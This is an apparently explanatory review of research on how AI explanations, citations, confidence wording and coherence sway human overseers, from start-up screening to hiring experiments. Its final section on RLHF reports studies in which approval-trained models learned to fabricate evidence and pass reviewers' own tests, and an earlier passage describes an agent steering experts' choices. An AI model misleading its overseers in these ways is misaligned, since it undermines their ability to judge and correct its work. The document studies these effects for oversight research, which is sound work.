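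The researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data they used to evaluate the remedy, which makes it look somewhat better than it is. But when they averaged over all possible cut-offs for GPT-3.5, readers still had a calibration error of 20 points and a discrimination score of 0.65, both better than with the default explanations. Another experiment, with 81 people and less formulaic wording, gave similar results.

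Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's calibration but not their decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Their accuracy did not rise because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful may still not know a better one. An overseer who learns that a report is doubtful could make more use of that information by sending the report back or ordering a check.

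According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers believes that developers can train models to explain themselves in this way. One obstacle is that models are biased towards their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's. The difference was largest when the models expressed their confidence in words, with an average increase of 26.8%. Developers would therefore do better to base the wording on internal probabilities, as Steyvers and colleagues did, than to ask the model how confident it is.

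A warning may also make readers trust everything less. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 4,927 American adults read Google's AI-generated answers to questions such as whether gun control reduces crime. Some saw orange highlighting where the AI had low confidence, and others also saw green highlighting where it had high confidence. Highlighting reduced trust whether it signalled high or low confidence. The experiment measured trust in the answers, so it does not show whether highlighting helped people find errors.

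### Harder problems and a newer model

The three models in the calibration study are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used a later model, DeepSeek R1, and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school but probably could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

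| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| Arguments that it was right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. Arguments in favour of an answer raised acceptance by 14 points when the answer was right and by 4 when it was wrong, so judgments became more accurate overall (58% against 54%). Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of 4 or even 7 points could easily be due to chance. People shown arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is the most promising result. It resembles the experiment in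 which students predicted votes with less bias after considering the side they had not read.

### Medical advice that readers would have followed

In another experiment, 300 people without medical training evaluated answers to health questions. Doctors on an online platform had written some, and an AI model had written the rest. Physicians had already rated each AI answer as high or low in accuracy, so the researchers could compare what readers believed with an independent judgment.

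The readers could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. They also tended to say they would follow the inaccurate advice, even when it was potentially harmful or would lead them to seek care they did not need.

This is stronger evidence of false acceptance than a rating of trust alone, though people may not do what they say they would. It does not show why they believed the answers, because the AI's text may have differed from the doctors' in length, tone, organisation and completeness, and the experiment did not vary these one at a time.

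Readers may distrust the label "AI" even when they trust what an AI writes. Li and Aral found that people trusted the same information less when it was presented as AI-generated than when it appeared as ordinary search results. In the medical experiment, people trusted accurate AI answers more when told that the answers came from a doctor.

### Citations that few readers open

Citations direct readers to evidence outside the text, but they can also make an answer look reliable to someone who never follows them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot any questions they liked. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others got pages chosen at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

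People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust more than random ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (10%), and those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have exposed problems, or people may have checked answers they already doubted.

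In Li and Aral's larger experiment, references increased trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. People who trusted the AI more also spent less time evaluating its results, so those most likely to accept a bad reference may also be less likely to look at it.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from users who asked their own questions and compared answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search. Here too, users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an AI system judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

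The researchers used a model in which the chance of preferring one answer to another is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the difference between the two answers' scores. One extra unit of supporting citations, on a standardised scale, added 0.29 to an answer's score. One extra unit of irrelevant citations added 0.27. Either would give the answer about a 57% chance of winning against an otherwise equal one. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

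These are correlations, and an answer that makes more claims may have both more citations of each kind and more useful content. People also voted for the answer they preferred, which may not be the one they thought was more accurate. The randomised experiments are better evidence that citations themselves cause trust.

### How often the citations support the text

Readers who trust citations without opening them can be misled if the citations are inaccurate. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

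As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 steps to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

These figures may be too low. Onweller and colleagues relied on an AI judge, which they adjusted after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. They also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some it may not have been meant to support. Other tests have produced higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another, on harder tasks, in which the best system scored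 65% for citation quality.

Newer models can be made to quote their sources. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash attached a word-for-word quotation from the source to between 95% and 100% of their medical claims. An exact quotation may still not support the claim, but a reviewer can check a claim against a quotation much faster than they can search a whole document.

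Checking a few citations can be worthwhile when errors are this common. Suppose 16 of a report's 40 citations do not support the text. A reviewer who picks four at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 16. Finding such errors is much easier than finding the rare mistakes of an aid that is right 98% of the time. However, this check tests only whether the sources support the claims, and the report may still have left out sources that disagree.

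### Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

Psychologists have proposed two reasons why a well-presented answer could be more convincing than it should be. One is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the same statement true when it was easy to read. However, these were single facts that most participants probably did not know, and a reviewer with a bus company's accounts has more evidence to judge by.

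The other mechanism is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write step-by-step explanations of them, and then rate themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps in their knowledge. People judged their knowledge of film plots much more accurately, so the illusion may apply more to a report's causal explanations than to its account of what happened.

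Explanations from an AI can have a similar effect. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a study in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 when they saw its explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. The same people made predictions with and without explanations, so practice may account for some of the added confidence.

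Palod and colleagues found another sign of this illusion. In 83% of cases, readers said that the arguments in favour of an answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 57% for the AI's actual reasoning. A different model had written those arguments after seeing the answer, so they could not have described how the first model reached it. An overseer could ask reviewers to explain a report's argument from memory before approving it. This might expose gaps in their understanding, but none of these studies tested it.

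### Which feature readers responded to

Good presentation does not always make AI text more trusted. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge abstracts of research papers. Each paper had the abstract its authors wrote, a version of it edited by an AI and one written entirely by the AI. Half the participants were told which was which, and the others had to guess.

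Those who guessed were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), about what chance would give. They identified only 3 of the 33 abstracts that the AI had written by itself. They did not clearly trust any of the three kinds more than the others. Participants who knew the source preferred the edited abstracts. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated their trust at 0.83 for edited abstracts, 0.78 for the originals and 0.54 for the AI's own. AI writing by itself therefore did not increase trust, although the model was small and old (Llama 3.1 8B) and a newer one might have done better. Akpinar and colleagues did not measure whether the abstracts were accurate, so the readers' trust may have been justified.

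None of these results can be attributed to coherence alone. A longer answer can connect more of its claims, a well-organised one is easier to read, and citations make a text look more thorough and easier to check. Random citations increased trust even though they add nothing to the argument, so they come closest to isolating one feature. To isolate coherence, researchers could give readers two versions of the bankruptcy report with the same claims, length, citations and reading difficulty, but remove the causal links between the claims from one version. Doing the same with the survival report would show whether the links raised confidence in the wrong conclusion as much as in the right one.

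## Evaluators who were given the model's reasons

An overseer usually has to act on an AI's advice as well as judge whether it is right. If researchers give two groups the same recommendation but show only one group the AI's reasons, any difference in their decisions should come from the reasons. A team from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve ran such an experiment on real applications to a competition. MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds and supports start-ups with a social purpose.

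### Screening start-ups with and without reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 228 people screened 48 of the 531 applications to MIT Solve's competition on access to health care. Screeners apply five tests and send an application on to outside judges only if it passes all of them. Three tests are mostly factual: whether the start-up has at least a prototype, addresses the competition's question and depends on technology. The other two call for judgment: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth a judge's time.

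OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed each application five times, once for each test, using examples of past decisions. Each time, it wrote out its reasoning and then gave the probability that the application met the test. The researchers treated any probability under 75% as a fail, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 applications and rejected 11 on factual tests and 17 on tests of judgment.

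Screeners saw either no recommendation, only the AI's verdict on each test, or the verdict with about 200 words of reasons. Each person worked under two of these conditions, chosen at random. Together they made 3,002 decisions. Everyone could read the full application and an AI-written summary, so nobody worked entirely without AI. Of the 228 screeners, 156 were students or recent graduates and 72 were MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, though Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, calls them all experienced evaluators.

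The table shows how often screeners made the same decision as the AI. The screeners in the first column had not seen its recommendation, so their figures show how often people would have agreed with it anyway.

| What the AI recommended | No recommendation | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual test | 59% | 82% | 79% |
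| Reject on a test of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| **All recommendations** | **54%** | **73%** | **75%** |

Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself. Adding reasons raised agreement by only two percentage points overall, but by 12 points when the AI rejected an application on a criterion that required judgment. Reasons made no clear difference when it rejected one on a factual criterion. A screener can check whether an application describes a prototype, and so whether the AI's reason is correct. The claim that an application is not worth a judge's time is much harder to check, so a well-written argument for it can persuade more easily.

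The 12-point difference comes from only 17 applications. Everyone who saw reasons for a given rejection saw the same text, so the result may depend partly on what GPT-4 happened to write about those few start-ups.

Time pressure may have added to the effect. The screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes for each application, but the reasons for all five tests would take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Screeners who had the reasons did not take longer to decide, so any time they spent on the AI's text left them less for the application, whereas a reviewer under less time pressure could read both.

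### The good proposals that people failed to rescue

Agreeing with the AI more often is harmful only when the AI is wrong. In this experiment, a false negative is a good proposal that a screener rejected, and a false positive is a weak one that a screener passed. A screener who follows the AI in rejecting a good proposal makes a false acceptance, because the screener has accepted a wrong recommendation.

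In an ESSEC Knowledge interview, *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for proposals that the AI rejected but experts later rated very highly. Screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation overrode it 80% of the time on these proposals, while those who also saw its reasons did so 40% of the time.

According to the working paper, when screeners saw no reasons, they overrode 80% of the AI's bad rejections and 40% of its rejections overall. When they saw reasons, they overrode 40% of the bad rejections and 35% overall. They had lost most of their ability to tell the AI's good rejections from its bad ones, but a manager who tracked only the overall override rate would have missed this because that rate had barely changed.

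If both sets of figures describe the same decisions, they also suggest that the AI rejected very few good applications. It rejected 28 applications. If three of them were good, a 40-point fall in the override rate for those three would lower the overall rate by 4.3 points, nearly the whole difference. If more than three were good, screeners with reasons must have overridden the AI's correct rejections more often than screeners without them, which seems unlikely. About 20 people judged each application in each condition, so the figures probably come from many decisions about a handful of start-ups.

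A 2026 version of the paper compares the screeners' decisions with those of a panel of four experts. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of that version by the technology firm Okoone, reports that reasons reduced false positives but "substantially" increased false negatives. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each error is. If losing a good start-up is five times as bad as wasting a judge's time on a weak one, the reasons must prevent more than five false positives for each false negative they add. In fraud detection, where missing a real case may be the worse error, a push towards caution could be useful.

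The researchers think people give negative information more weight than positive information, and find a rejection easier to justify when they are unsure. They also argue that screeners read the AI's reasons instead of checking the application. But the design made extra rejections likely, because GPT-4 was instructed to reject any doubtful application. It passed 42% of the applications, while screeners without a recommendation passed 68%, so agreeing with it mostly meant rejecting more. An AI more lenient than its overseers might lead them to more false positives instead.

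### Whether the decisions got better

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether people who saw reasons made better decisions than people with no recommendation. For the working paper, MIT Solve's judges rated the 48 proposals separately. A wider gap between the judges' average ratings of the proposals that screeners passed and those they rejected means better screening. The table gives that gap, in points on the judges' scale.

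| What the judges rated | No recommendation | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of advice improved the screening. The working paper concluded that the bare recommendation did best, but the differences between the last two columns are small enough to be due to chance. The abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) fits these figures better. It reports that both AI groups did better than unaided screeners, and that reasons brought no improvement over a bare recommendation. Wright quotes the 2026 version as reaching a harsher conclusion, that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas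 narrative explanations do not".

The new measure of quality probably explains at least part of the change. A gap in average ratings depends on how good or bad each proposal was, while a comparison with a panel's decisions counts every error equally. Suppose most proposals are rated about 3.7 and the panel would pass anything above 3.5. If the AI's reasons persuade a screener to reject one proposal rated 2 and another rated 3.6, the screener makes one more correct decision and one more error, so accuracy doesn't change. But the two rejected proposals have an average rating of 2.8, so the gap between passed and rejected proposals grows.

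On both measures, the model's reasons gave people no benefit beyond that of the recommendation alone. It is less certain whether they would have done just as well without AI. That depends on how much worse it is to reject an excellent proposal than one that barely deserved to pass, which neither measure shows.

### Was it the coherence of the reasons?

The 2025 abstract reports that the persuasiveness of the AI's reasons and their consistency across the tests drove people's agreement with it. A screener may have found it easier to reject a start-up if the AI's comments on its prototype, technology and overall quality all supported rejection. Lane and colleagues suggest that people used coherence as a shortcut for deciding whether the AI was right.

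This experiment is closer to a test of coherence than most of the research on AI-written text, but the researchers randomised only whether people saw reasons, not how coherent those reasons were. A very poor application is likely to fail several tests at once, so the AI's comments on it will be consistent and the screener will have good grounds to reject it. Screeners would then agree with the AI more often when its reasons were consistent, even if they paid no attention to consistency. Researchers could isolate the effect of consistency by showing different people either consistent or inconsistent reasons for the same rejection.

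Consistency across the tests could also be real evidence, up to a point. GPT-4 assessed each test in a separate run, so it did not write its comment on quality to match its comment on the prototype. This makes its five assessments more independent than five paragraphs of one report would be. But the same model read the same application each time, so if GPT-4 misunderstood what a start-up did, it could make the same mistake in all five.

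The working paper also used screeners' mouse clicks to measure how closely they examined each application. It concludes that people who saw reasons and clicked more were more likely to override the AI's factual rejections, but its own estimates do not support this. For these applications, more clicks went with fewer passes in every condition. The estimated slope was −0.39 without a recommendation, −0.22 with a bare one and −0.11 with reasons. Among people who saw reasons, those who clicked a lot therefore overrode the AI slightly less often than those who clicked little. This negative link was weaker than in the other conditions, but the data do not show that closer attention protected anyone from the AI's reasons.

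### Neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive reasons

If persuasive writing makes people follow an AI, more persuasive reasons should make them follow it more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), using questions with known answers. Of 320 people recruited online, half used census records to predict whether an American earned more than a certain amount, and the other half predicted whether a secondary-school student had passed a course. All participants saw a table of facts about each person they were judging and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 72–76% of the time on income and 67–69% on passing the course.

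A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty, so neither could account for much of the difference between styles. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one. Reviewers of real reports seldom get this feedback.

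People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase with a persuasive explanation was slightly smaller and could have been due to chance, and extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance any further. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, and neither did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but the results supported neither prediction.

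The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. People also took much longer to decide after reading them. A report that calmly explains its conclusion might therefore be riskier for an overseer than one that pushes it hard, since a neutral tone gives the reader no reason to be suspicious.

It may seem odd that people followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and there are only two possible answers, then

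change in accuracy = *a* × (rise in following right predictions) − (1 − *a*) × (rise in following wrong predictions)

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. People's accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points, which is too little to detect reliably with 80 people in each group. If the explanation instead makes people 3 points more likely to follow the AI when it is right and 7 points more likely when it is wrong, their accuracy does not change.

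Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations this difference shrank, because reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. The researchers had not planned this analysis before they saw the data, so the result needs to be confirmed by a further experiment. It does agree with Ayoubi's figures from MIT Solve, and it comes from a task whose right answers did not depend on anyone's opinion.

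About 30% of people who saw only the AI's prediction did better than the AI, as did 31% of those who also saw a neutral explanation. In the two persuasive groups, 23% and 24% did better. These differences could easily be due to chance.

### An adviser that lacked an important fact

Reviewers often know something that the AI does not. For example, a councillor may have heard from the bus operator's bank, or an interviewer may have met the candidate. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge when an AI shows its reasoning.

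In their experiment, 752 people decided which job candidates to hire. Each candidate had a rating from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and later also for personality fit. A formula determined the right answers:

log-odds of hiring = constant + 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

An extra point for education multiplies the odds that the candidate is the right hire by about 2.7, and an extra point for personality fit by about 4.5. Participants did not see the formula and had to work out from ten past decisions what mattered.

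For the first 20 candidates, participants saw the same two ratings as the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not see it. Participants made a decision on each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. They earned money for each correct decision. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and another saw three.

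| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Every group used the extra information and relied on the AI less after receiving it. But people who saw the AI's reasoning reduced their reliance less and gained less accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to use less of what they knew. The shortfall was modest, at most 3.2 points, or less than one decision in 20. A smaller gain also does not prove that the later decisions were worse. The reasoning had made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when relying on the AI was sensible, so they had less room to improve.

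Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so they were not just using its recommendation to avoid thinking. Making people decide first is a common proposal for preventing automation bias, and several MIT Solve screeners suggested it. It may well help, but in this experiment the AI's reasoning still swayed participants. Telling them what the AI was missing did not help either.

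Extensive reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning, unlike in the calibration study, where longer explanations made readers more confident. The brief version already gave a complete argument for the recommendation, so the additional reasoning may have added little. This suggests that cutting a report down to its main argument would not make readers much more critical of it.

### Whether expertise protects readers

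The MIT Solve experiment gives some evidence that expertise can make evaluators less easily swayed by an AI's reasons. When the AI recommended passing an application, seeing its reasons raised the pass rate by about 16 points among students but only 3 among the organisation's staff and reviewers. Part of the difference may be that these experts already passed most of the same applications, so the AI had fewer decisions to change. When the AI recommended rejection, its reasons influenced experts and students about equally.

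Léonard Boussioux, another of the researchers, says in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically, as if looking for proof, but agreed with it most of the time. Good reviewers should usually agree with an AI that is usually right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that their scrutiny was useless. But it does mean that careful reading does not guarantee a different answer.

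Expertise seems to offer even less protection when a question has no clear answer. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four choices between defensible methods. Unknown to the specialists, a coin flip decided which method the agent would favour for each choice, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

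The specialists chose the method the agent favoured 86% of the time, when 50% would mean it had no influence. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. More than half of the specialists felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

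Neither method was wrong, so these were not false acceptances. The specialists may also have gone along with the agent because it was doing the work, not because its arguments convinced them. There was no comparison group, with an agent that stated a preference without arguing for it, to test this. The concern for overseers is that anyone who afterwards asked these specialists to explain their reasoning would have heard a fluent case from a qualified person, with little sign that an AI had supplied it.

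Some medical evidence is consistent with this. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which family doctors and people without medical training looked at images of skin. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations could do more harm than good in some situations.

### What makes a reason useful

Reasons can also improve decisions, for example when they make the advice easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI on a reading-comprehension task. They could check the AI's answer by doing the task themselves or by studying its summary and explanation, which was just as hard. Many accepted the answer without doing either. The researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation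 when it is simpler than the task.

This fits the results at MIT Solve, where the AI's reasons swayed screeners most on criteria that required judgment. To check a 200-word explanation of why an application is weak, a screener has to reread the application and form a separate opinion, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

People can sometimes notice more of an AI's errors when they see only its confidence estimate than when they read its explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports on experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues. In one, people who read the AI's fluent explanation corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, while those who saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right corrected 37.5%. But the differences across the four kinds of support tested just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues first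 presented the result as a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper, dropped the phrase and concluded that no kind of support works best for every task.

An explanation can also show readers how to combine the AI's advice with what they know. Suppose an AI gives a borrower a 20% risk of default, and the lender knows that the borrower has just lost their job, which triples the odds of default. If the AI took the job loss into account, the right figure is still 20%. If it did not, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and the risk is 43%. The lender cannot tell from the prediction alone which figure is right, but could tell from an explanation that lists what the AI considered.

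Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that such explanations improved accuracy when they complemented what participants privately knew, but that participants undervalued them. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, showing the AI's reasoning made people use their own knowledge less. The results may differ because the interviewers already knew what the AI had left out. They could learn nothing new about it from the AI's reasoning, which mostly gave them arguments for the AI's choice.

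People who reject advice after reading the reasons are not necessarily more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 points more likely to override an AI if its explanation highlighted gender instead of facts relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. In Chan's main experiment, people acting as lenders also overrode the AI more often when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers, even though its recommendation would have made the most money. Those lenders may have cared more about fairness than profit. But when their own pay depended on repayment, participants tended to avoid the explanations.

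The same sentence in a report can therefore help one reader and mislead another. One reason the report gives for predicting the bus operator's bankruptcy is that the bank will refuse to renew its loan. A councillor who has seen the bank's letter agreeing to renew it can reject the conclusion at once, which would not have been possible if the report had only predicted bankruptcy. For a councillor who has not seen the letter and has no time to ask for it, the stated reason only makes the report more believable.

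## Models trained on human approval

The experiments so far measured how people respond to an AI's answers. Developers also use such responses to train models, so features that win people's approval can become more common. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next words in a huge collection of text, which makes it fluent but not reliably helpful. RLHF then changes how it answers, in three steps:

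1. People compare different answers to the same request and rank them. If several people rank the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority rule.
2. The developer trains a second AI, called a reward model, to predict those rankings. It gives each answer a score.
3. The language model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

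Some methods train on human preferences without a reward model, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats them much like methods that use one.

Training on human approval doesn't have to include a check against the facts. Accuracy raises an answer's score only if the people ranking the answers can recognise it. Length and citations may also raise the score, since both make readers more confident even in wrong answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most compelling way to understand what the method does is to look at style.

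### What a rising approval rate can hide

The share of answers that people approve has two parts:

approval rate = (share right × approval of right answers) + (share wrong × approval of wrong answers)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and half are wrong. Reviewers approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 40 + 20 = 60 answers, of which 67% are right. After training, half the answers are still wrong, but reviewers now approve 64% of the wrong ones. They therefore approve 40 + 32 = 72 answers, of which only 56% are right. The model is as accurate as before, but an overseer who relies on the reviewers will accept more wrong answers. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio of an approval has fallen from 2 to 1.25.

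The developer would see approval rise from 60% to 72%. The model could also have reached 72% by getting 80 answers right instead of 50, with reviewers as careful as before. In that case, 89% of the approved answers would be right. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so neither the developer nor the training process can use it to distinguish them.

### The first direct test

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on human approval learn to mislead real reviewers. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive people. Wen and colleagues instead trained models to win approval and then checked both the answers and the reviewers' judgments of them.

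In the reading task, a small model (Llama 2, 7B) chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. The researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the programming task, another small model wrote programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the model when its programs passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

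Thirty-five experienced readers and ten student programmers then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the programmers had ten for each program. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so readers could check only parts of the passage in front of them.

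| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Reviewers' judgments that were wrong, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Reviewers' judgments that were wrong, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

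Correctness barely changed, but false acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading set-up and 18.3 in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase was not due to the trained model failing on questions that were harder to judge. After training, reviewers in the first set-up were wrong more than half the time. If about half the answers were right both before and after training, the figures imply that the share of right answers reviewers approved also fell by about 10 percentage points.

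The reviewers put in as much effort after the model was trained on human approval as before. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

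### How the wrong answers became more convincing

One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both before and after training, the model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. Before training, it supported this with loose reasoning about how publishers might spend their savings. After training, it presented what looked like a quotation from the passage, naming researchers and giving figures such as $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Wen and colleagues say the model fabricated this evidence. A reviewer wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The figures described national economies, not publishers' income, so they would not have supported the answer even if genuine.

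Training also made the model's arguments for wrong answers more coherent. Before training, these arguments often contradicted themselves, and one began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. Afterward, they were more consistent and their errors of cause and effect were subtler. Inconsistency had exposed some wrong answers, and training removed much of that warning without making the answers right, so coherence became poor evidence of correctness. Wen and colleagues based these findings on examples and reviewers' comments, which do not show how much of the rise in false acceptance came from coherence and how much from invented evidence.

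On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's own tests, while the untrained model's usually failed the first one. In one example, the program that fooled the reviewer passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the model had become good at passing.

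### What the reward model could not see

While trying to build on this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, both reward models scored arguments about a story without seeing the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was.

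The language model also received little of each story, because the code cut off everything after the first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut versions with the originals, and it rated about 86–88% of the cut versions as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and to write an argument for it.

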